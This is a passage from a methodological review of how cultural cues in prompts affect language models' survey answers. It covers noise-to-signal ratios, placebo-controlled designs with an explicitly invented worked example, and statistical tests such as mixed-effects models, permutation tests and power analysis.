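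Ren and colleagues also checked that the models still responded to risk or time where it mattered, since a model that ignored the persona would look perfectly stable. Definite preferences sometimes weakened this response. In one set of scenarios, preferences such as a liking for muted colours reduced Qwen3 32B's response to the trait being tested to 82 per cent of its original size, even on decisions unrelated to those preferences. A trait also seems to affect relevant and irrelevant decisions through the same mechanism. When Ren and colleagues stopped five models from attending to the description of the risk or time trait while they compared the options, the unwanted shifts fell by 72 to 88 per cent, but the intended response to the trait almost disappeared.

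In a cultural prompt, "aged 45" should hold age constant better than "of no particular age", but it may also weaken the effect of "from Japan". A researcher can test for this by taking items where age should be irrelevant and comparing the effect of the country with and without the stated age.

### Knowing a culture without using it

A model may be able to recognise a cultural cue and describe the relevant custom, yet still give its usual answer. Miao and colleagues tested this with units of measurement, for which each country has a correct answer. After a conversation, the user showed the model a picture and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. In a separate test, the model had to identify the user's country.

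With one hint, such as Fnac or a French phone number, the best model in each family identified the country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two hints it was almost always right. Its choice of units improved much more slowly with more hints. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the country, so they evidently already had the knowledge. Smaller models still fell short. Human annotators who played the chatbot chose the expected units a little over 85 per cent of the time.

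A cultural cue may therefore change no more answers than a house number does, even when the model knows the culture. The model may not use what it knows unless prompted to. The cue may be too weak, which the researcher can check by asking the model what country it suggests. Or the model's usual answer may already be correct. Without any cue, the models mostly used metric units, which are right for most of the ten countries. A French cue should not change an answer already in degrees Celsius, so a flip rate would not show that the model knows what people use in France. Prices are a better test, because the models' default was nearly always the US dollar.

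Inverse prompting tests knowledge more directly. An ordinary cultural prompt names a country and asks the model to behave like someone from it, while an inverse prompt shows the model a person's behaviour and asks which country they come from. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, argue that the inverse test is fairer because choosing from a few countries is easier than producing a whole pattern of behaviour. A model might fail the ordinary task because the task is hard or because of how the prompt is worded, rather than because of bias.

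In one study, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya 23 had to identify a country from what readers in India, Mexico and the United States found hard to understand in English book reviews, or from simulated versions of those difficulties. The models did better with the real difficulties, which suggests that they have information about how these readers differ that the simulations fail to reproduce. The simulated readers from the three countries may instead have been more alike, and so harder for anyone to tell apart. For individual readers, performance fell and was nearly the same for real and simulated behaviour, so information about what a country's readers tend to find difficult is apparently little help in recognising one of them.

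Inverse prompting needs controls too, because a model can identify a country from a name or spelling even if it has learned nothing about that country's readers. A researcher can remove those clues, as Feng and colleagues did with names, and then shuffle the countries among the readers to confirm that accuracy falls to chance.

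## How much of a model's score on a cultural values survey is noise

Noise in a model's score on a values survey can hide how the model differs from others. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models. On 42 per cent of the model–question pairs, noise from reruns and rewording was larger than the differences between models. None of their prompts named a country, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a model's response to a country is noise.

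### From ten answers to a point on a map

Tao and colleagues placed models and countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten survey answers to two coordinates. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, national goals, the qualities children should learn, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable.

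To draw the map, Tao and colleagues standardised each answer by subtracting the question's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a ten-point question wouldn't outweigh a four-point one. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers along which people differ most. The two leading sums, PC1 and PC2, give the coordinates after a rescaling:

$$x = 1.81\,\text{PC1} + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,\text{PC2} - 0.01.$$

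A higher $x$ means more emphasis on self-expression, and a higher $y$ means more secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. A model's position is calculated from its ten answers in the same way as a respondent's.

Researchers read this position as the model's culture because the map works well for countries. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), surveys since the early 1980s have reproduced the two dimensions, and countries' relative positions have been very stable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's figure that the dimensions explain 71 per cent of the variation between societies. So when five GPT models landed nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, it seemed natural to say they had those countries' values.

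But a model that gives one answer per question is more like a single respondent than a country. Among individuals, Tao and colleagues found that the two dimensions explained only 39 per cent of the variation. A country where 40 per cent of people trust others gets an intermediate score for trust, while a model that always chooses "most people can be trusted" gets the same score as a country where everyone trusts others. One changed answer can therefore greatly change a model's position on the two dimensions.

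### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad tested three commercial models and nine small open ones, including AceGPT 7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt and different random seeds. They also asked each question with 30 prompts, which combined the ten descriptions of the respondent from Tao and colleagues, such as "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard prompts only introduced the question, the friendly ones invited the respondent to share a view, and the combative ones demanded a direct answer.

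For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The denominator, called the cultural signal, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

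A little instability can push the ratio of seed spread to between-model spread above 1. On the trust question, which has two options, Yi 6B gave the same answer under all 30 prompts, but its seed spread was 0.48, which is what you would get if three answers out of ten differed from the rest. The spread between models was 0.44, so the ratio was 1.11.

Under all 30 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused to answer the one on national pride. That left 117 of the 120 model-question pairs. The median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 pairs and 2 for 14 pairs. The table shows seven of the models, with their positions under the standard tone.

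| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 | Self-expression ($x$) | Secular values ($y$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| AceGPT 7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Yi 6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 3.28 | 0.53 |

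A stable model isn't necessarily a good guide to any human culture. Qwen 2.5 3B was the most stable of the twelve, but its position was off the top of the published chart. Yi 6B was the noisiest, yet it landed within 0.1 units of the average GPT position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study. They describe their ratio as a check of reliability (whether answers are consistent), not validity (whether they measure culture).

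Refusals make the ratio harder to interpret. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT on abortion, and it is based on only five usable answers across seeds and nine across prompts. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change how noisy it looks. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT refused the original question about God's importance. With that wording, God was the noisiest topic, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

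### What the noise-to-signal ratio leaves out

Some of the 49 failures depend on the formula. If the effects of seeds and prompts are independent, it is their variances that add up, not their standard deviations. Suppose the seed spread is 0.2, the prompt spread is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. Simple addition gives

$$\frac{0.2+0.9}{1.0}=1.10,$$

so the pair fails. The root sum of squares gives

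$$\frac{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.9^2}}{1.0}=0.92,$$

so it passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise. That makes a pass more convincing, but it makes a failure less so. With the root sum of squares, their published spreads put about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1.

The ratio also describes a single answer, while a position on the map is usually an average of several. Averaging over ten independent wordings would reduce the noise in the example from 0.92 to about 0.29, which may be why Yi 6B's average position looks ordinary. But averaging can't remove a shift that all ten wordings share, such as one caused by their tone.

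For cultural prompting, the main problem with the noise-to-signal ratio is that its "cultural signal" measures only how much the models' default answers differ from one another. Suppose twelve models all gave typical Japanese answers when told they were Japanese and typical Brazilian answers when told they were Brazilian. They would be responding perfectly to culture, but because they agree with one another, the signal would be zero under either prompt and any noise would make the ratio infinite. If the twelve models instead ignored the country and each stuck rigidly to a different answer, the ratio would be zero, even though they weren't responding to culture at all.

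A meaningful prompt can also affect answers much more than the choice of model does. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), which tested political rather than cultural attitudes, found that the framing in the system prompt explained 88 to 96 per cent of the variance in answers, depending on the topic, while the choice of model explained less than 3 per cent. Noise that is large compared with the differences between models might therefore be small compared with the effect of a country cue.

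The ratio can also be low when rewording often changes a model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 rewordings of the question about homosexuality differently from the first wording, but the ratio was only 0.57 because the models' average answers to that question differed so much.

Claude's ratios are probably too low. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded a seed spread of zero for Claude on all ten questions because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and they ran the model at deterministic settings. They acknowledge that the true spread could be higher. A researcher can measure it without a seed setting by rerunning the prompt at a temperature above zero.

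### A change of tone and the Western lean

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, the largest shift of any model, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11. For comparison, GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study was 2.42 units, and naming the country reduced that distance by 0.85.

The comparison is rough because the two maps have different scales. Tao and colleagues fitted theirs to individual people's answers, while Nguyen and Ahmad fitted theirs to the averages of 88 countries and then applied the same rescaling. Averages vary less than individuals do, so a one-point change in a model's answer probably moves the model further on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. Mistral gave usable answers to the questions on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so part of its shift may come from which prompts it answered.

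The effect of tone was partly systematic. The combative tone moved the models towards secular values by 0.51 units on average. This shift may not be pure noise, since a model told to be decisive could reasonably give more extreme answers. "A world citizen" isn't neutral either, because it suggests a cosmopolitan outlook.

The models still leaned Western. Every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell on the self-expression side, and the average position of the ten was only 0.39 units from the earlier GPT position. But the individual models were about 2.1 units from that position on average, and their scores for secular values ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models generally lean towards self-expression much better than the claim that a particular model resembles Finland.

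Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the survey itself may partly cause the lean. They doubt that training data explains it, because the three Qwen models from China also leaned towards self-expression and the Arabic-focused AceGPT had no position. This is weak evidence, since we can't infer much about AceGPT's values from a missing position and all the prompts were in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in 11 models and 16 languages, found more variation between prompting languages than between models on all 14 topics, by a median factor of 3.4.

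### What happens when the prompt names a country

Testing whether a single model responds to a country requires varying the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, did this for 40 countries with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and recent Gemini and Qwen models. They asked each model how a population's answers would be distributed, rather than having it role-play one person, and averaged ten replies.

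When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. This map has a smaller scale than the others. Naming the country cut the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24, which is better than the error of about 0.40 that would come from placing every country at the world average.

Daryani and colleagues didn't include a placebo cue, but an irrelevant detail would be very unlikely to move the estimates towards 40 different positions. This is good evidence that the models responded to the meaning of the country's name. The study doesn't show how much the wording matters, because it used the same system prompt throughout.

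Models may do worse when they play a person from a country than when they predict what such a person would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 101 World Values Survey questions, with 13 country-language combinations. It measures how far a prompt moved the answers from the model's English default and, separately, how much closer it brought them to real people's answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The largest possible distance is 1.

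| Prompt | Change in answers | Movement towards people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| User says they are from the country | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| Model plays a person from the country | 0.193 | 0.031 |
| Model predicts a person's answer | 0.261 | 0.073 |

Changing the language alone moved the answers about 70 per cent as far as the persona prompts did, without making them more accurate. The persona prompts were also in the local language, so part of their effect may come from translation. Prediction gave more accurate answers than role-play for three of the four models and equally accurate answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

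The gains are small partly because a single answer can't match a divided public. If half a country agrees with a statement and half disagrees, either answer leaves a large gap. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt, so there is no way to compare the changes with the variation from rerunning the same prompt.

### Changing the format of the survey

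*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much models' survey answers changed when the answer options were reversed, and when the model was asked for either an option's number or its full text. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries in the human data.

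They also had the models rate job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons, what role it played, and how many points the scale had. Testing these four variations on six cultural dimensions made 24 comparisons, and 13 showed an effect significant at the 1 per cent level.

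Not all of these changes were trivial. The hiring manager prompt mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the job applicant and career coach prompts don't. Role had its largest effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, which a phrase about progress might well influence.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues tested whether a few cultural dimensions can stand in for the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered a 24-question survey as a person from each of its 13 countries. They then grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on only one or two of the six dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real survey data, so surveys that cover few dimensions may be misleading whether people or models answer them. Differences between models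 may also have affected the groupings, because no two models answered for the same country.

To test steering, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Optimising the prompt automatically on half the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from one country are a better guide to another country's views than a model prompted to represent it.

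The ratio of 6.14 is suspiciously high. If 0.114 is the typical standard deviation between countries on a question, two countries typically differ by about 0.16. Random choices from a four-point scale would then give a ratio between two and three, and a ratio of 6.14 would require the models to miss by almost the whole length of the scale on nearly every question. A mismatch in how the study processed the two sets of answers, such as a reversed scale, could explain this better than poor role-play. Both ratios measure accuracy rather than cultural conditioning, because neither shows whether a model prompted as Japanese is closer to Japan than to Brazil.

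The final experiment shows how leaving out a neutral answer option can create an apparent bias. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would save, using 11 countries. Its answers ranked the countries when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time it could. The forced choice may have turned tiny differences between near-tied options into a ranking. But the neutral answers don't prove that the model has no preference, because training may have taught it to stay neutral on such questions.

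### Running every reasonable version of a prompt

Instead of choosing a single format, a researcher can use specification curve analysis, which *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes as listing the reasonable ways to do an analysis, running them and showing the full range of results. For a language model, the choices to vary include prompt wording, temperature and model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Some versions showed an effect well above the human range, and others showed the opposite effect.

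Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied the method to a persona's politics, a demographic rather than a cultural cue. They set out 2,592 possible specifications (combinations of prompt and settings) across six models, and tested 600 on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The difference between Democratic and Republican personas went in the same direction in 95, 95 and 83 per cent of the specifications tested, compared with a chance threshold of about 49 per cent.

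The prompt still had a considerable effect on the answers. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16 per cent of the variance, compared with 6.5 per cent for the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A single prompt would therefore usually have shown the right direction of the gap between the parties, but would have estimated its size poorly. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap was also 1.71 to 2.17 times as large in the models' answers as in the real survey.

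## How to design an experiment that can tell the two apart

In a preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues called on researchers to rethink the control experiments they use with cultural prompts. Later studies provide most of what a better experiment needs. The hypothetical design below draws on them to test whether a model responds to Japanese culture, and all of its results are invented.

### Stating the claim and choosing the items

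The researcher first writes down a claim that the results could contradict. For example, the claim could be that cues suggesting Japan move this model's answers towards Japanese people's answers more than irrelevant cues of the same form do, on everyday questions whose answers differ between countries. "This model understands Japanese culture" is too vague for the results to contradict.

Researchers also have to state in the claim whose answers count as Japanese. Wedgwood and colleagues compared each model with survey respondents who lived in the country and were interviewed in the language of the prompt. In a country with several languages, these respondents' answers can be quite different from the national average.

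Sensitive items need answers from real people in at least two countries. *BLEnD* (2024), for example, provides answers to the same everyday questions from 16 countries and regions. Its multiple-choice version uses other countries' answers as the wrong options, so a wrong choice can show which country the model's answer fits. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) extends the collection to 33 datasets, which native speakers wrote and annotated.

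Many of these questions have more than one acceptable answer. If "rice" is acceptable for both Japan and another country, the item can't distinguish them. The researcher should therefore keep only items for which no two of Japan, a comparison country (here Germany) and the United States share an acceptable answer. If a question names a country, the researcher should remove the name so that only the cue identifies the country. Japan and Germany are examples, and the choice depends on which countries the data cover.

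Neutral items should come from questions that people have already screened, because Mukherjee and colleagues found culturally sensitive questions in datasets that were supposed to be neutral. The neutral items should also be hard enough that the model gets some wrong. This example uses 200 sensitive and 200 neutral items.

A pilot needs different items from the main experiment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour and chose the two that had shifted most. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both, because reusing the old ones would have counted some chance results as evidence.

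### Crossing cues, wordings and runs

All the cues complete the same sentence, such as "You are a person who …". Eight endings suggest Japan ("lives in Japan", "grew up in Osaka", "often eats miso soup"), eight suggest Germany through matching details, and eight are placebos ("lives in Flat 12", "takes the number 9 bus", "likes the colour green"). The placebos mix several kinds of irrelevant detail.

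The researcher then writes eight wording variants of the sentence, all of which address the model directly, and combines every cue with every wording and every item. If one wording makes the model more careful, it does so with Japanese and placebo cues alike, and most of its effect disappears when the researcher compares them. With two runs of each prompt, the total is

$$400 \text{ items} \times 24 \text{ cues} \times 8 \text{ wordings} \times 2 \text{ runs} = 153{,}600 \text{ calls}.$$

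That is fewer than the 270,000 prompts each model answered in the 2024 placebo experiment. Two runs are enough to estimate the average rerun floor. If the model's interface reports the probability of each answer, a single run gives a more precise estimate.

Setting the temperature to zero to avoid a second run can increase the variance between questions, which more reruns can't reduce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100, which triples the variance between questions.

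### Fixing a signed outcome in advance

The outcome here is the share of answers that match Japan's answer or, on neutral items, the correct answer. The researcher counts refusals as failures to match and reports how many each cue produced. For a values survey without a single right answer, the outcome could instead be how closely the model's answers match the distribution of Japanese people's answers.

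Before the main run, the researcher writes down this outcome, the main estimate, the statistical tests and the smallest effect worth caring about. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) shows the value and limits of such a plan. The experiment sent messages about a water network to 120 simulated residents of a fictional Italian town, along with a placebo message on another subject. It met all seven success criteria that Degli Esposti had set in advance. But one message, meant to be weakly positive, had a negative effect until Degli Esposti rewrote it. The rewrite was sensible because the original text mentioned unresolved problems, but the expected order of effects is weaker evidence after a rewrite than it would have been at the first attempt. The same is true of a cultural study that replaces a cue after seeing its results, so such changes belong in the pilot.

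### The main estimate

The main estimate is the effect of Japanese cues relative to placebos on sensitive items, minus the same difference on neutral items. It is the same double subtraction as for flip rates, but with a signed outcome. The invented results are:

| Items | Japanese cues (% matching) | Placebo cues (% matching) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 64 | 53 | +11 |
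| Neutral | 88 | 88 | 0 |

The estimate is therefore

$$(64-53)-(88-88)=11 \text{ percentage points}.$$

As with flip rates, a cue may move neutral answers less because those items are easier. To compare items of different difficulty, the researcher can convert each percentage to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Going from 53 to 64 per cent raises the log-odds by 0.455. On neutral items, the same increase in log-odds would take the model only from 88 to 92 per cent. A cue with the same effect on both kinds of item, in log-odds, would then give an estimate of 11 − 4 = 7 percentage points, even though culture played no part.

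In the invented results, the neutral score doesn't change, so the estimate is positive on both scales. If the model had started at 99 per cent on neutral items, the same shift in log-odds would have raised its score by only 0.4 points, probably too little for this experiment to detect. The neutral items should therefore be hard enough to leave room for a detectable rise in the score.

The subtraction can also make a harmful cue look effective. Suppose Japanese cues lower the neutral score from 88 to 80 per cent, perhaps because the model starts imitating an accent. The main estimate then rises to 11 − (−8) = 19 points, although the model matches Japanese answers no better than before. The higher estimate would be right only if the cues lowered the score on sensitive items by the same amount and their cultural meaning offset that loss. Researchers should therefore publish all four percentages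 with the estimate.

### Testing Japan against Germany

An 11-point gain over placebos might have little to do with Japan. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared three open models' internal states with and without a country in the prompt, for 75 countries. A model given no country behaved as if the prompt had named the United States. The further a country's name moved the model's internal state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. If naming any foreign country moves a model away from American answers, some of its new answers may match Japanese ones by chance.

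To check for this, the researcher scores the answers given under Japanese cues against Germany's answers, and the answers given under German cues against Japan's. No extra calls are needed for this beyond the German cues already in the design. These are invented results for the 200 sensitive items:

| Cues | Match Japan's answers (%) | Match Germany's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 53 | 25 |
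| Japanese | 64 | 28 |
| German | 59 | 35 |

Japanese cues raise agreement with Germany by three points, which suggests a general shift away from the model's usual answers. German cues raise agreement with Japan by six points, so only five of the original 11 points are specific to Japanese cues. For Germany's answers, the German cues do seven points better than the Japanese ones. The average of the two,

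$$\frac{(64-59)+(35-28)}{2}=6 \text{ points},$$

measures how much better the right country works than the wrong one. If all foreign countries had the same effect, it would be zero.

Two studies have swapped countries in a similar way. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave a Qwen model profiles based on respondents to the European Social Survey. The median correlation between the model's answers and those of the respondents' own country was 0.40 when the profile named no country and 0.34 when it named a different country. The study concludes that this drop is possible only if the model reads the country label. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because arbitrary effects of the name's tokens could also lower the correlation. But adding the correct name raised the correlation by a large amount, and arbitrary effects are a poor explanation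 for both results.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) steers a model with a profile of each country's survey answers. Replacing the profile with another country's made the average result worse in all four tests. But the right profile did better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, depending on the test, and by chance alone it would do better in 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The average alone would have hidden how little the right profile helped in many countries, so a study of several countries should report each country's results separately.

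Even when a cultural prompt has a specific effect, the model's answers may exaggerate the culture. If 60 per cent of Japanese people give the most common answer to a question, a model that gives that answer every time still gets a perfect score on this design's outcome. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how much the distribution of answers differed between countries, first among people and then among simulated respondents. When prompts gave only a country of birth and residence, the divergence among simulated respondents was between 184 and 501 per cent of the divergence among people.

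Part of that excess may come from too little variety within each country, because all 300 simulated respondents from a country had the same description. The measure also has no direction, and as Chae and colleagues note, it could stay the same if two countries swapped places. It is therefore useful alongside the signed outcome but can't replace it.

### Model calls are not independent observations

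Suppose a model matches Japan's answers on half of 50 items. Miller gives the standard error of such a score as

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or seven percentage points. Now suppose that the researcher runs each item 100 times and treats the 5,000 answers as independent. The formula then gives 0.7 points, but the experiment still covers only 50 questions. If the model's true rate of matching is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent across items, even unlimited reruns can't bring the standard error below about four points.

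Treating reruns of a test as the sample can produce absurdly large effect sizes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) did this with three reruns, and one comparison gave an effect of more than 30 standard deviations. The paper warns against reading that number as a normal effect size, and says that a test on its 5,000 individual problems would have been stronger.

Related items also provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Six questions about New Year celebrations form a similar group. So do paraphrases of the same question, which is why Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question but used the question as the unit of analysis.

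Cues and wordings are samples as well, because the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about Japanese cues in general. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, breaks the total error down by source. A simplified version for this design is

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cues}}}{C}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wordings}}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reruns}}}{NCWR}.$$

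$N$, $C$, $W$ and $R$ are the numbers of items, cues of each type, wordings and runs. Each $\sigma^2$ measures how much the main estimate varies from one item, cue, wording or run to another. Adding items shrinks only the first and last terms. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

Here is the calculation for the 11-point estimate, ignoring wordings and reruns. Suppose the difference between Japanese and placebo cues has a standard deviation of 30 points across sensitive items and 15 across neutral ones. With 200 of each, the items contribute a standard error of 2.4 points. Suppose also that pairing one Japanese cue with one placebo gives estimates that vary with a standard deviation of six points from pair to pair. Eight pairs contribute 2.1 points, and the combined standard error is

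$$\sqrt{2.4^2+2.1^2}\approx 3.2.$$

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 17 points. With a single pair of cues, it would run from about −2 to 24, and even a million items would barely narrow it.

A mixed-effects model does this accounting automatically. It predicts each answer from the conditions that the researcher chose, and treats items, cues and wordings as random samples:

$$\text{log-odds of a match} = \beta_0+\beta_1 J+\beta_2 S+\beta_3 JS+\text{item}+\text{cue}+\text{wording}.$$

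$J$ is 1 for Japanese cues and 0 for placebos, and $S$ is 1 for sensitive items and 0 for neutral ones. $\beta_3$ is the main estimate in log-odds. A Japanese cue should matter more for a question about breakfast than for one about leisure, but the model as printed gives it the same effect on every sensitive item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends random slopes where effects vary like this. Here, they would let the effect of Japanese cues vary by item, and the gap between sensitive and neutral items vary by cue and wording. Leaving them out would usually make the interval too narrow.

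NIST's *New Report* notes that, for benchmark scores, a claim about questions like these 200 needs wider intervals than a claim about these 200 alone. It also says that mixed models can give more precise results than simple averages but require more assumptions.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. For each of the eight Japanese and eight placebo cues, the researcher subtracts the share of matches on neutral items from the share on sensitive ones, then compares the average for Japanese cues with the average for placebos. If cultural meaning has no effect, the label "Japanese" is arbitrary, and relabelling the cues should often give a difference at least as large. There are 12,870 ways to label eight of the 16 cues "Japanese", and the p-value is the share of them that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The test holds the items fixed, so it doesn't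 show whether the result would carry over to other items.

Many researchers would use a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. A sign test would count the items on which Japanese cues beat placebos, and a Wilcoxon test would also account for the size of each difference. Both tests assume that items provide independent evidence, but an arbitrary effect of the word "Japan" can push many items in the same direction.

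Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that paraphrasing alone can make a test find a difference far too often. They asked simulated shoppers to read a customer's message about buying sneakers and say whether they would want the product too. They split 50 paraphrases of the message into two sets and tested for a difference between them. Since both sets described the same product, a test at the 5 per cent level should have found a difference about 5 per cent of the time. With 50 shoppers, the sign test found a difference in 31 to 72 per cent of trials, excluding one model that always said yes. In some settings, both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test found a difference in more than 80 per cent of trials.

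Helm and Priebe also present a proof that the sign test must fail when a paraphrase shifts many shoppers in the same direction. The proof has a gap because its model gives both messages identical paraphrase effects, which cancel in the difference between the messages' scores. In the sneaker experiment, each set had its own paraphrases, so the effects didn't cancel. For the Wilcoxon test, the evidence is only experimental. In practice, both tests can still fail when comparing Japanese and placebo cues, because the cues necessarily contain different words.

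Their alternative is a permutation test on wordings. The researcher averages the difference between the two conditions for each wording, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages to see how large a difference chance would produce. In the sneaker experiment with 50 shoppers, this test gave false positives in 2 to 8 per cent of trials.

The sign-flip test needs more than five wordings to reach p < 0.05. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With eight wordings, it is about 0.008. In a cultural study, this test shows whether the result holds across wordings, but it can't rule out an arbitrary effect of the word "Japan" that appears with every wording. The test that relabels cues is therefore more important.

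### Testing many countries

A study that tests 40 countries at the 5 per cent level has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and no country has a real effect. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models that includes two standard corrections. Holm's method sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The library applies either correction to every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper.

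Correcting for multiple comparisons also affects the choice of test. The first threshold in Holm's method is 0.00125. A sign-reversal test can't produce a p-value that small with eight wordings and would need at least 11.

### Power, and claims of no effect

Power is the probability of detecting a real effect. A test at the 5 per cent level has 80 per cent power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The Japanese experiment has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the smallest effect it can detect with that power is about nine points. Doubling the number of items would lower this to 7.6 points, doubling the number of cues would lower it to 7.9, and doing both would lower it to 6.3.

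For a simple comparison on paired items, Miller gives the number of items needed to detect an effect of size $\delta$. If reruns add no noise, the formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the differences between the two conditions. Miller's example looks for a three-point difference and arrives at 969 questions. This contains an arithmetic slip. Two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 differ with a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough. Either way, a three-point cultural effect is far beyond the reach of the 50 items per dataset in the 2024 placebo experiment.

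Studies disagree about how best to use additional calls. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for most of the error and wording for less than 3 per cent. In the shopping experiment, Helm and Priebe gained the most from adding wordings. With 50 shoppers and a Mistral model of 14 billion parameters, running 20 wordings five times each detected the difference between sneakers and boots in every trial, while running five wordings 20 times each detected it in 49 per cent. Both studies found that extra reruns help least. A small pilot, analysed with the variance formula above, can show whether items, cues or wordings most limit precision on a particular task.

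A non-significant result doesn't establish that culture has no effect, as the pain audit showed. If the estimate is close to zero, the usual remedy is a procedure called two one-sided tests, which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The researcher chooses a margin, such as five points, and tests both whether the effect is above −5 and whether it is below +5. Passing both tests at the 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval that lies entirely within the margin.

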